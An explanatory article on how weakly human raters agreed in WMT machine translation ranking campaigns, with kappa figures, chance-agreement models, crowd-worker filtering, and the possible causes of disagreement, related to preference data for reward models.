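# Low rater agreement in WMT translation rankings and what it suggests for preference data

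## What did WMT ask its raters to do, and how is their agreement measured?

WMT is a yearly research meeting on machine translation. It began in 2006 as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and became the Conference on Machine Translation in 2016, keeping the old abbreviation. In its main shared task, the organizers release training data and a test set of news articles, research groups submit their systems' translations of the test set, and raters judge the results. From 2007 to 2016, the raters mostly ranked competing translations of the same sentence from best to worst. The organizers also published figures on rater agreement, which was weak. Different raters often ordered the same translations differently, and raters often contradicted their own earlier answers. Developers of language models now collect similar comparisons, so WMT's findings have become relevant outside translation.

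*Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and Metrics* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2010) describes WMT10, an evaluation of 104 translation systems and 41 combinations of systems, working between English and Czech, French, German or Spanish. The test set had 2,489 sentences from 119 news articles, and a professional agency supplied a human reference translation of each sentence. More than 120 people, including the competing researchers, spent a total of 337 hours judging the translations.

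WMT's organizers compute automatic scores, which are far cheaper than human judgments, but do not let them decide the result. The best-known automatic measure, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with the reference translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues called automatic measures "an imperfect substitute for human assessment", made the human evaluation primary, and used it to check the automatic measures. The 2016 results illustrate the risk of ranking systems by BLEU. A rule-based system, PROMT, won that year's English–Russian task by a wide margin, but *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) warned that rule-based systems get much lower BLEU scores than statistical ones. The policy still held in 2025, when Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues released a ranking based on automatic measures in *Preliminary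 Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and told participants that the official human evaluation would supersede it.

The organizers use the raters' judgments as the standard for checking everything else, so they need some evidence that those judgments are sound. They chose agreement as that evidence.

### One ranking task

WMT tried several forms of human evaluation in its first decade, including separate scales for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency. A chart in WMT's 2016 results slides, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), shows that it used sentence ranking in all ten campaigns from 2007 to 2016 and no other method in more than two. Direct assessment, in which raters score one translation at a time, first appears in 2016. Researchers have since returned to showing raters several translations together, as in *Contrastive ESA*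 (2026).

In the ranking task, the rater saw a source sentence, its reference translation and the outputs of five systems, without names and in random order. The rater ranked each output from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The instructions were short. *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) reports that raters were asked to "rank the translations from best to worst (ties are allowed)". The instructions did not define "best" or explain whether a wrong word is worse than a clumsy sentence.

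The largest task in 2013 had 19 competing systems, too many for anyone to rank in one sitting, so the software drew five at random for each ranking. The organizers relied on a large number of draws to compare every system with the others often enough.

In an example from the 2013 findings, the German source is *Vor den heiligen Stätten verbeugen*, roughly "to bow before the holy sites", and the reference translation is "Let's worship the holy places". The table shows the five outputs from that example, with invented but plausible ranks and the comparisons they imply.

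| Output | Translation | Rank | Resulting comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Bow down to the holy sites | 1 | better than C, B, A and E |
| C | To the holy sites bow | 2 | better than B, A and E |
| B | Before we bow to the Holy Places | 3 | better than A and E |
| A | Before the holy sites curtain | 4 | equal to E |
| E | Before the holy sites pay | 4 | (none left) |

A set of five outputs contains ten different pairs (4 + 3 + 2 + 1). Each comparison has three possible outcomes, since the first output can be better than, equal to or worse than the second. The organizers picked this sentence for their paper because the researchers who ranked it had agreed unusually well, yet one of them still preferred B to D, while eight preferred D.

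Expanding the rankings into pairwise comparisons discards the size of the gap between ranks. D at rank 1 and C at rank 2 give the same comparison as D at rank 1 and C at rank 5. The expansion also makes the data look more plentiful than they are. The ten comparisons come from only five labels, which the rater submits together, and most of the ten follow logically from the others. For example, if D beats C and C beats B, D must beat B. In 2016, the expansion produced even more comparisons per ranking. Many systems produced word-for-word identical outputs, so the organizers showed each distinct output once and copied its rank to every system that had produced it. Bojar and colleagues therefore got 569,287 comparisons from 32,499 rankings, 75% more than they would have got at ten per ranking.

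In 2010, WMT scored each system by the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, found that counting ties this way could change which system scored higher. In the English–Czech task, CU-BOJAR scored 65.6% to PC-TRANS's 62.1% when ties counted as successes, but 45.0% to 49.4% when only wins did. They recommended leaving ties out of the score, and by 2013 the organizers were doing so. A ranking with three outputs tied then yields seven usable comparisons instead of ten. WMT still counted ties as a third outcome when measuring agreement.

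### Raw agreement and kappa

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item, and intra-rater agreement is how often one rater repeats a judgment when shown the same item again. Measuring either requires repeated items, which random draws from a large pool would seldom produce, so the WMT10 organizers planned for repeats. Each rater worked through batches of 20 screens, with three sentences per screen. Nine screens drew on a pool of 60 sentences, so that different raters would see the same material, and nine drew on the full pool of 1,000. The last two were exact repeats of screens from the same batch, including the systems shown, and were used to measure intra-rater agreement.

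The simplest figure to compute from such repeats is raw agreement, P(A), the proportion of repeated comparisons in which both judgments have the same outcome. But some of this agreement can happen by chance. In their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio point out that two people who label items at random will agree half the time if there are two categories and a third of the time if there are three. Chance agreement is higher when one category is much more common than the others. If 95% of the items belong to one of two categories, people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

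Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(E) is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Complete agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

At WMT10, different raters gave the same outcome in 65.8% of the comparisons they shared. The organizers assumed that all three outcomes were equally likely by chance, so chance agreement, P(E), is 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or 1/3. Kappa is then (0.658 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.487, a little under halfway from chance to complete agreement. When a single rater judged the same item twice, raw agreement was 75.5% and kappa was 0.633.

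In their 2011 paper, Bojar and colleagues objected to setting chance agreement at one-third. If a rater picks one of the five rank labels at random for each output, two outputs tie with probability 0.2, and "better" and "worse" have probability 0.4 each. Two such raters would agree with probability 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.36. Bojar and colleagues preferred to estimate chance agreement from the frequencies in the real data, where ties made up 16.8% of all comparisons. The remaining 83.2% splits evenly between "better" and "worse", at 0.416 each, because the order of outputs in a pair is arbitrary. Chance agreement is then 0.028 + 0.173 + 0.173, or 0.374.

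| Model of chance | Better / equal / worse | P(E) | Kappa for P(A) = 0.658 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.487 |
| Random choice of rank labels | 0.400 / 0.200 / 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.466 |
| Frequencies in the data | 0.416 / 0.168 / 0.416 | 0.374 | 0.454 |

The drop from 0.487 to 0.454 is small, as the 2011 paper notes. It matters mainly for comparing campaigns, because the organizers had adopted the data-based method by 2013, and kappas computed by different methods should not be compared directly. WMT's papers use "kappa" throughout, but Artstein and Poesio reserve "Cohen's kappa" for a version that estimates chance separately for each rater. They call the equal-likelihood version S and the version with one set of frequencies for all raters Scott's pi.

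The reference translation caused a larger distortion. In 2010 the organizers included it among the outputs as if it were another system, partly to catch careless raters. Raters judged it better than or equal to its rival in about 96% of comparisons, and these easy judgments raised agreement. Without the comparisons involving the reference, raw agreement falls to 62.6% and kappa to 0.439, or to 0.403 when chance agreement is estimated from the data. Because the exercise was meant to distinguish between machine outputs, 0.403 is the fairest single figure for WMT10.

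Raw agreement can overstate a weak result by much more than this. WMT10 also tried non-expert raters hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the talk *WMT10 Shared Tasks*, Koehn (2010) reported that these raters agreed on 46.6% of comparisons, but their kappa was only 0.198.

This form of kappa also treats all disagreements equally. If one rater prefers D to C and another calls them equal, that lowers measured agreement as much as if the second rater had preferred C. Weighted coefficients give partial credit for near misses. Artstein and Poesio think they are more suitable for many language tasks, although the resulting values are even harder to interpret.

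### When is agreement good enough?

WMT's papers interpret their kappas using a scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). It labels values up to 0.20 "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent words for the strength of agreement in one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, classified patients who might have multiple sclerosis.

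Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts for research, has stricter standards. Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 rule of thumb is that values above 0.8 show good reliability, while values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. This strictness makes sense because the coded text is the finding, and a finding that other coders cannot reproduce is worth little. Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 boundary with great caution, as Artstein and Poesio note, and he later came to regard 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose.

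The two conventions lead to opposite conclusions about WMT10. By Landis and Koch's labels, agreement between raters was moderate at 0.487, and raters' agreement with themselves was substantial at 0.633. By Krippendorff's rule, neither figure supports even a tentative conclusion. The 0.403 for machine outputs alone is on the border between "fair" and "moderate", so the choice of chance model, which matters little elsewhere, can change its label. None of these cut-offs follows from a theorem. Artstein and Poesio, after reviewing a decade of practice in their field, called deciding on an adequate level "little more than a black art". They add that agreement doesn't prove correctness, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

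### Preference data

Comparisons of language model responses have the same basic form. A model produces two or more responses to one prompt, a person picks the best or ranks them, and the developer records the choice. These records are called preference data. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training raises the scores of responses that people chose and lowers the scores of those they passed over, so the reward model learns to predict how much people would like a response that nobody has judged. The language model is then trained further to produce responses with high predicted scores. WMT pooled its comparisons to rank whole systems, whereas a reward model has to score each response.

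## How low was agreement on the rankings?

WMT adopted ranking because its raters had agreed poorly on an earlier task. In 2006 they gave each translation two scores from 1 to 5, one for fluency and one for adequacy. The fluency labels ran from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English", but nobody told the raters how many errors, or what kind, separated one level from the next. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) observed that many raters either made up their own rules or used the scores to rank the competing translations. So in 2007 the organizers asked raters to rank the translations directly. They also kept the two scales, to compare the methods within one campaign, and added a third task in which raters ranked translations of a short phrase from the sentence.

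More than 100 people spent 330 hours on the three tasks. Each rater judged 10% of the items twice, and 40% of the items came from a pool that all raters shared.

| Task in 2007 | Kappa between raters | Kappa for the same rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Adequacy score | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Fluency scores, converted to comparisons | 0.281 | 0.535 |
| Adequacy scores, converted to comparisons | 0.307 | 0.544 |
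| Sentence ranking | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Phrase ranking | 0.540 | 0.738 |

The first two rows overstate the benefit of ranking. They count two raters who give a translation a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing, even if both prefer it to the translation it is compared with. The converted rows compare only which of two translations each rater scored higher, with equal scores counting as a tie. On this measure, ranking raised agreement between raters by 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 using the unconverted scores.

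Ranking was also quicker. Raters took an average of 20 seconds to rank a sentence and 26 seconds to give it its two scores, so Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended replacing the scores with ranking. They described agreement on sentence ranking as moderate, but 0.373 is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale they used.

### The record to 2016

Between campaigns the organizers changed who did the ranking, whether the human reference translation counted as one of the outputs, and how they calculated kappa. The table therefore gives the basis for each figure and lists 2011 and 2012 twice.

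| Year | Raters | Kappa between raters | Kappa for the same rater | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Mostly researchers and volunteers | 0.373 | 0.623 | All comparisons pooled; chance set at one-third |
| 2010 | Mostly researchers and volunteers | 0.409 | 0.580 | Pooled; chance estimated from the data; no references |
| 2011 | Mostly researchers and volunteers | 0.320 | 0.512 | As 2010 |
| 2012 | Researchers, volunteers and paid workers | 0.284 | 0.455 | As 2010 |
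| 2011, recomputed | As above | 0.395 | 0.583 | Mean of language pairs; references included |
| 2012, recomputed | As above | 0.330 | 0.407 | Mean of language pairs; no references |
| 2013 | Researchers and paid workers | 0.260 | 0.479 | As 2012, recomputed |
| 2013, researchers' share | Researchers | 0.403 | 0.560 | As 2012, recomputed |
| 2014 | Researchers | 0.367 | 0.522 | As 2012, recomputed |
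| 2015 | Researchers | 0.405 | 0.595 | As 2012, recomputed |
| 2016 | Researchers | 0.357 | 0.529 | As 2012, recomputed |

The organizers began to estimate chance agreement from the data in 2011, and Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2011) recalculated the 2010 figure in the same way in *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*. Their result, 0.409, is slightly higher than the 0.403 given earlier because they also took the frequency of ties only from comparisons between machine outputs.

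The drop in agreement from 2010 to 2011 worried the WMT organizers. Part of it comes from a difference in coverage, since the 2010 figure includes system combinations and the 2011 figure doesn't. In 2011, raters agreed more on the combinations (0.389) than on the individual systems (0.320). Agreement on individual systems also varied by language pair, from 0.264 for German–English to 0.477 for Spanish–English.

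Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, called the falling agreement in the campaigns from 2008 to 2012 "a worrying trend". The three pooled figures for 2010 to 2012, which the organizers calculated on the same basis, do fall steadily. But the fall started from a high point. With chance set at one-third and the references left out, agreement was 0.439 in 2010, well above the 0.373 of 2007. The final drop, in 2012, also coincided with Mechanical Turk workers joining the main ranking task.

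WMT used a new annotation tool in 2013 that led to a slightly different calculation of agreement, so Bojar and colleagues recomputed the 2011 and 2012 figures to allow a fair comparison. This raised the 2012 figure for agreement between raters from 0.284 to 0.330, although part of the difference comes from averaging across language pairs instead of pooling all the comparisons.

The yearly means up to 2015 come from Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, who left out the Spanish pairs that WMT no longer ran. They cautioned that the 2011 mean of 0.395 is too high because it includes comparisons with the reference translation. Excluding those comparisons had lowered the pooled 2011 figure by 0.055, and a similar correction would bring the mean down to about 0.34. The 2013 mean of 0.260 also appears to be slightly wrong,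 since the eight language pairs in its column average 0.251.

Kappas are easier to interpret as raw agreement. If chance agreement is 0.37, which is typical of these campaigns, a kappa of 0.40 means that two raters give the same outcome in 62% of comparisons, and a kappa of 0.26 means they do so in 53%.

### Researchers and paid workers in 2013

Mean agreement was lowest in 2013, the largest campaign in the series. WMT collected 942,840 comparisons that year, against 101,969 the year before. About 280,000 came from researchers, whom the organizers asked to judge 300 sentences for each system they had entered. About 664,000 came from Mechanical Turk, where 463 people earned $0.25 for every three rankings.

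The organizers ran the researchers' evaluation first so they could use its clearest results as control items for the workers. A comparison qualified as a control if the researchers who preferred one output outnumbered those who preferred the other by more than five. In the holy sites example, D against B qualifies, at eight to one. The organizers rejected the work of any worker who saw at least ten controls and failed more than half.

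This check was easy to pass. A worker who assigned ranks at random would get a control right 40% of the time, if ties count as failures. Assuming ten independent controls, that worker would pass 37% of the time.

The table gives the 2013 kappas by language pair. The bottom row is the simple mean of the ten pairs, including Spanish.

| Language pair | Between raters, all | Between researchers | Between workers | Same researcher | Same worker |
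|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 0.244 | 0.342 | 0.279 | 0.483 | 0.478 |
| English–Czech | 0.168 | 0.408 | 0.075 | 0.547 | 0.242 |
| German–English | 0.299 | 0.443 | 0.324 | 0.643 | 0.515 |
| English–German | 0.267 | 0.457 | 0.239 | 0.649 | 0.452 |
| Spanish–English | 0.277 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 0.605 | 0.537 |
| English–Spanish | 0.206 | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.468 | 0.492 |
| French–English | 0.275 | 0.405 | 0.321 | 0.585 | 0.565 |
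| English–French | 0.231 | 0.434 | 0.237 | 0.630 | 0.486 |
| Russian–English | 0.278 | 0.315 | 0.324 | 0.363 | 0.477 |
| English–Russian | 0.243 | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.582 | 0.500 |
| Mean | 0.249 | 0.397 | 0.255 | 0.556 | 0.474 |

Researchers agreed with one another about as well in 2013 as in the better years. The overall figure was low because twice as many comparisons came from workers who agreed much less. Agreement between workers was worst for English–Czech, at 0.075, barely above chance. Those workers were not following stable personal preferences either, since their agreement with their own earlier judgments was only 0.242.

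The gap between the two groups was much larger for translations out of English, where researchers averaged 0.41 and workers 0.20, than for translations into English, where researchers averaged 0.38 and workers 0.31. One plausible reason is a shortage of workers fluent in the other languages. When Graham and colleagues ran their own evaluation on Mechanical Turk, very few workers took tasks in languages other than English.

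In seven of the ten language pairs, agreement among all raters was lower than agreement among either the researchers or the workers alone. For French–English, for example, it was 0.405 among researchers, 0.321 among workers and 0.275 among all raters. The overall figure includes comparisons that a researcher and a worker both judged, and agreement on those must have been lower still. So the workers were less consistent with one another than the researchers were, and the two groups also tended to prefer different translations.

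Bojar and colleagues could not tell why the researchers agreed with each other more than the workers did. They suggested that the workers might have rushed, or that the researchers might share habits from judging systems they knew well. If shared habits explain the gap, the researchers' higher agreement is weaker evidence that they judged quality better.

The organizers also tested whether requiring workers to pass a larger share of the controls would increase agreement between them. They recalculated agreement at increasingly strict thresholds for Russian–English, the only language pair with enough data.

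| Controls passed | Rankings left | Kappa between workers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16,605 | 0.234 |
| 60% | 9,999 | 0.337 |
| 70% | 3,219 | 0.360 |
| 80% | 1,851 | 0.395 |
| 90% | 849 | 0.336 |

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement comes from the first step, which keeps 60% of the rankings. Raising the threshold to 80% adds another 0.058 but leaves only 11% of the original data. The drop at 90% may be noise, since so few rankings remain. Bojar and colleagues concluded that a threshold of 60% might have worked better for them.

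That conclusion is less certain because the first row conflicts with the figures by language pair, which put agreement between Russian–English workers at the ordinary 50% threshold at 0.324, not 0.234. The findings do not explain the difference, but the two numbers contain the same digits, so one may be a misprint. If 0.324 is correct, raising the threshold from 50% increased agreement by only 0.013 at 60% and 0.071 at 80%.

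Bojar and colleagues also cited a remaining gap between the filtered workers and the researchers as a sign that the two groups approached the task differently. Russian–English had no such gap: the researchers' agreement was only 0.315, lower than the workers' at every threshold from 60% up.

Graham and colleagues object more broadly that if the organizers keep only workers who agree with the researchers' consensus, those workers will tend to agree with one another, whether or not they judge quality any better. A worker who is consistently more lenient than the experts can fail the test. Higher agreement after filtering is therefore weak evidence of better judgments.

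### Researchers only, from 2014

WMT stopped using paid workers in 2014. The number of comparisons fell to 328,830, about a third of the 2013 total, but the organizers needed less data because they had a new statistical method for ranking the systems. Mean agreement between raters rose from 0.260 in 2013, when paid workers were included, to 0.367 in 2014. Agreement among researchers alone fell slightly, from 0.403 to 0.367.

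The researchers' figures for 2013 to 2016 are the most comparable, and they show no trend, at 0.403, 0.367, 0.405 and 0.357. The languages changed from year to year, with Hindi, Finnish, Romanian and Turkish added and Spanish and later French dropped. But all four years included translation in both directions between English and Czech, German and Russian, and the mean over those six pairs was close to the overall figure each year, at 0.397, 0.367, 0.408 and 0.358.

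Bojar and colleagues called the 2015 average the best they had ever observed, though it is no higher than the 0.409 for 2010. They had made the task easier that year. The software merged outputs that differed only in capitals, punctuation or spacing before raters saw them, so some screens had fewer than five translations to rank. The organizers did not count the resulting ties as agreement, but they thought the shorter lists and clearer differences had helped raise agreement. In 2016 they merged only identical outputs and filled the screens back up to five where they could. Agreement fell again, although other things had changed too.

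Figures for single language pairs changed much more from year to year than the means did. Researchers' agreement with each other on Czech–English rose from 0.305 in 2014 to 0.458 in 2015, then fell to 0.244 in 2016. Raters' agreement with themselves on German–English went from 0.344 to 0.801 in a single year, and the 0.344 is lower than the agreement between different raters on the same pair (0.368). Some of these kappas are based on few repeated items. In the recomputed 2012 data, Spanish–English raters agreed with themselves perfectly, which Bojar and colleagues attributed to having hardly any data. The yearly means are therefore a better guide than the figures for any one pair.

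From 2013 to 2016, researchers' mean agreement with themselves, corrected for chance, stayed between 0.52 and 0.60. Assuming the same rate of chance agreement, a researcher who saw the same two translations again gave a different answer 25% to 30% of the time.

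## Why did raters disagree?

Some raters ranked the same translations differently when they saw them a second time, so differences in taste between raters cannot be the whole explanation. Taste could still explain some of the disagreement between raters, because someone who cares most about grammar will rank translations differently from someone who cares most about meaning.

The WMT10 figures give a rough idea of how much disagreement taste could explain. Leaving out comparisons with the reference, two raters disagreed 37% of the time. On the same basis, Bojar and colleagues (2011) reported a kappa of 0.601 for raters' agreement with themselves, which means raters contradicted their own earlier answers 27% of the time. If all raters had shared one standard and applied it just as inconsistently, two raters would also have disagreed 27% of the time. Differences between people therefore explain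 only about 10 of the 37 percentage points. The true share may be even smaller, because raters saw the repeated screens in the same batch as the originals and may have remembered some of their first answers.

Most of the disagreement must then come from causes that also make a single rater inconsistent. The task may have been too demanding, the translations too hard to tell apart, or the raters careless.

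### Long sentences and crowded screens

The median source sentence in WMT10 had 20 words. To rank its translations, a rater had to read the source, the reference and five outputs, about 140 words in all, and remember the errors in each output while putting them in order. Bojar and colleagues plotted kappa against sentence length and found that agreement fell steeply as sentences got longer. With comparisons against the reference excluded, agreement between raters was reasonably high only for sentences of up to about ten words. For longer sentences, it did not reliably reach 0.4, the threshold for "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

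Long sentences take more reading. They are also harder to compare because, as *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) pointed out, systems make their errors in different parts of the sentence. *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2010) suggested that raters cope by breaking a long sentence into phrases and judging those separately. Different raters break it up in different ways, and a rater who sees the sentence again may break it up differently. This would explain why raters contradict themselves as well as one another, although Denkowski and Lavie did not test it directly.

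In the 2007 campaign, raters agreed much more on short phrases than on whole sentences, which supports the idea that length affects agreement. Some of the difference may have come from ties that were easy to judge, since two systems are more likely to translate a short phrase identically.

Raters may also have disagreed because they saw too many outputs at once. Bojar and colleagues recommended showing fewer outputs at a time or splitting long sentences at clause boundaries. According to the online bibliography *Manual Metrics*, Vilar and colleagues had already found in 2007 that both kinds of agreement were higher when raters compared only two systems. WMT's organizers kept showing five. In a retrospective published in *Translation Evaluation* (Rehm, Burchardt and colleagues, 2016), six of the organizers explained that they had tried larger and smaller sets and that five seemed a good compromise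 between efficiency and reliability, but they gave no agreement figures for the alternatives.

In a pilot study in the same volume, Bojar, Děchtěrenko and Zelenina tracked raters' eye movements during the ranking task. Eight native Czech speakers, five of whom had ranked translations for WMT before, judged English–Czech outputs from the 2013 campaign. Each rater worked for up to an hour with their chin on a rest, and the researchers recalibrated the eye tracker after every screen. The raters completed 163 screens in total, averaging 75 seconds per screen.

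The study found no sign that raters disagreed because their attention faded as they worked through the five outputs. They tended to spend less time on outputs lower down the screen, but they disagreed no more about those than about the ones at the top. The correlation between disagreement over a pair and its position on the screen was only 0.02. Eight raters are too few to settle the matter, though, and the researchers described their results as "more of a proof-of-concept".

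### Six raters and two systems

Bojar and colleagues also had people compare just two outputs at a time, using two English–Czech systems from their own university. CU-BOJAR was a statistical system built on the Moses toolkit. CU-TECTO analyzed the grammar of the source sentence and generated a Czech sentence from the analysis, so its output was mostly grammatical but often used the wrong words. The two systems had appeared together on 81 WMT10 screens, covering 63 sentences. Raters had preferred CU-TECTO 37 times and CU-BOJAR 29 times, with 15 ties.

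Each system's main author and four other people then judged all 63 sentences without knowing which system had produced which translation. They could prefer either translation, call both fine or call both wrong.

Agreement was still poor. Kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.242 to 0.615, with a mean of 0.407. All six raters chose the same label for only 24% of the sentences. The mean is almost the same as the 0.403 for machine outputs in WMT10's five-way rankings. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the re-annotation had four labels instead of three outcomes and covered only one pair of systems. But if crowded screens had been the main cause of disagreement, a direct two-way comparison should have clearly improved agreement.

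The labels chosen by the two authors show where they disagreed.

| CU-TECTO's author (down) / CU-BOJAR's author (across) | CU-BOJAR better | CU-TECTO better | Both fine | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-BOJAR better | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CU-TECTO better | 2 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Both fine | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

CU-BOJAR's author and CU-TECTO's author agreed on 35 sentences and disagreed on 28, for a kappa of 0.387. They preferred opposite systems in only two of the 28. In another 15, CU-TECTO's author rejected both translations while CU-BOJAR's author picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one in 22 of 24 cases, though these may have been the easiest sentences to judge.

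So more than half of this pair's disagreement arose because one author called both translations wrong more readily than the other did. Favoritism may also have contributed. Bojar and colleagues think each author unwittingly recognized his own system and slightly preferred it. In ten of the 15 cases where only CU-BOJAR's author picked a winner, he picked CU-BOJAR.

The other four raters varied even more in how readily they rejected both translations.

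| Rater | CU-BOJAR better | CU-TECTO better | Both fine | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 32 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| Z | 25 | 27 | 2 | 9 |
| A | 24 | 23 | 5 | 11 |
| CU-BOJAR's author | 23 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| CU-TECTO's author | 11 | 18 | 7 | 27 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 5 | 36 |

Rater C called both translations wrong for 36 of the 63 sentences and rater D for only nine, so they must have disagreed on at least 27 sentences, even if they agreed on the relative merits of every pair. Three of the six raters preferred one system overall, and three preferred the other.

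Merging "both fine" and "both wrong" into a single label for ties did not improve agreement. Kappa for all six raters together went from 0.394 to 0.391. The raters' main difficulty was deciding whether to name a winner at all, and they still had to decide that with the merged label. WMT's ranking task had no "both wrong" label, but it allowed ties, so a strict rater could tie two bad translations that a more lenient rater would rank.

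Raters can also differ over whether to judge a translation against the source or the reference. For one of the 63 sentences, the English source was "FCC awarded a tunnel in Slovenia for 64 million", while the Czech reference meant that FCC *was awarded* the tunnel. Both systems translated the English faithfully. Three raters called both translations fine for that reason, and three called both wrong because they contradicted the reference. Bojar and colleagues suspect that translators produced the English and Czech versions separately from a Spanish original. The instructions did not cover conflicts between the source and the reference.

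Even a single rater may not always rely on the same text. When the raters in the eye-tracking pilot looked at the source or the reference, they spent 59% of that time on the source. They relied somewhat more on the reference as sentences got longer.

Removing the source text can make raters more consistent. In *How do Humans Evaluate Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Abdelali and colleagues (2015) asked 20 people, half of whom knew Spanish, to score Spanish–English translations one at a time from 0 to 100. The researchers put each person's scores on a common range, then measured each group's consistency by how little its scores for each translation spread around the group's average.

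| Texts shown with the translation | Spread, raters without Spanish | Spread, bilingual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Source and reference | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Reference | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Raters who didn't know Spanish were most consistent when they saw only the reference, while bilingual raters were least consistent in that condition. The differences are small, and everyone worked through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. Guzmán and colleagues nevertheless recommended using raters who know only the target language and showing them only the reference. In the FCC example, raters chosen and instructed that way would probably have agreed on the wrong answer, because the faulty reference would have given them good reason to reject two faithful translations.

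### Translation students

If raters disagree because they have different standards, people with similar training should agree more. *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees* (Vela and van Genabith, 2015) tested this by repeating WMT's 2013 English–German ranking task with translation students. The students followed WMT's instructions and ranked five outputs per screen, as WMT's raters had.

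In a pilot, 25 students and a lecturer received the same 200 screens, 20 of which were repeats. In the main study, 37 undergraduates each received their own sample of 200 screens. Each sample included 20 repeats and 20 sentences common to everyone. Only 14 people in the pilot and 19 in the main study finished.

| Raters | Kappa between raters | Kappa for the same rater |
|---|---|---|
| WMT researchers, 2013 | 0.457 | 0.649 |
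| Students, pilot | 0.494 | 0.745 |
| Students, main study | 0.510 | 0.772 |

The students seem more consistent on both measures, but their kappas are probably too high. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities of the three possible outcomes, so it cannot be lower than one-third. Vela and van Genabith list lower values, one of them only 0.095, for ten of the 17 people whose self-agreement they measured in the pilot. Understating chance agreement inflates kappa. Raising those ten values to the minimum of one-third reduces the pilot's mean self-agreement from 0.745 to 0.70, which halves the students' lead over the researchers.

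Vela and van Genabith do not list the chance values behind their inter-rater agreement figures, so nobody can correct those figures in the same way. On this measure, the students led by only 0.037 in the pilot and 0.053 in the main study, and an error of similar size could remove that lead.

Even at face value, a kappa of 0.510 is far from complete agreement. Vela and van Genabith concluded that the task does not require specialist knowledge, and that a homogeneous group with a good command of both languages is enough to reproduce WMT's results. Their study also suggests that shared training does little to resolve the disagreement. In the pilot, raters with similar training repeated their own earlier judgments from 52% to 100% of the time.

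### Errors that are hard to compare

Most of the students complained that outputs of roughly similar quality were very difficult to rank. To rank the sentences, they first had to decide for themselves which errors were worse.

Outputs can be hard to rank because they are nearly identical or because they are bad in different ways. Denkowski and Lavie imagine three translations that differ only in how they handle one source word. One mistranslates it, another omits it, and the third leaves it untranslated. A rater can see the differences and still have no good reason to prefer one error to another. Longer sentences produce harder choices, such as whether a wrongly negated verb is worse than several missing function words.

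The eye-tracking pilot found the same problem in real outputs. For each pair of translations, the researchers counted how often raters preferred the first, preferred the second or called them equal. They calculated the entropy of those counts, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when raters divide evenly among the three outcomes. Among the high-entropy pairs, they repeatedly found a fluent translation that distorted the meaning alongside one that kept the meaning but had grammatical errors. Raters may often have faced a similar choice between CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO, since CU-TECTO was strong in grammar but weak in vocabulary.

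This kind of difficulty can also make a single rater inconsistent. Someone who hasn't decided whether grammar matters more than meaning may favor the fluent translation one time and the accurate one the next. WMT's brief instructions gave raters no rule for choosing between them.

The evidence is weaker that agreement declined because systems became more alike. Kappa between raters, with chance agreement set at one-third, was 0.37 in both 2007 and 2008 and fell to 0.32 in 2009. Denkowski and Lavie attribute the decline to a growing number of similar systems. This is plausible, but they did not measure how similar the outputs were. Similar outputs can also raise agreement. If raters cannot separate a set of translations and all call them equal, that counts as agreement under kappa, as Denkowski and Lavie point out.

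### Carelessness

Some judgments are hard to explain except as lapses. In WMT10, PC-TRANS and CU-BOJAR both translated "It's not completely ideal" as *To není úplně ideální*. One rater compared these identical translations twice, ranking PC-TRANS 2 and CU-BOJAR 5 the first time, then PC-TRANS 5 and CU-BOJAR 4 the second. The sentence was short and the same person gave both rankings, so neither length nor differing standards can explain the inconsistency.

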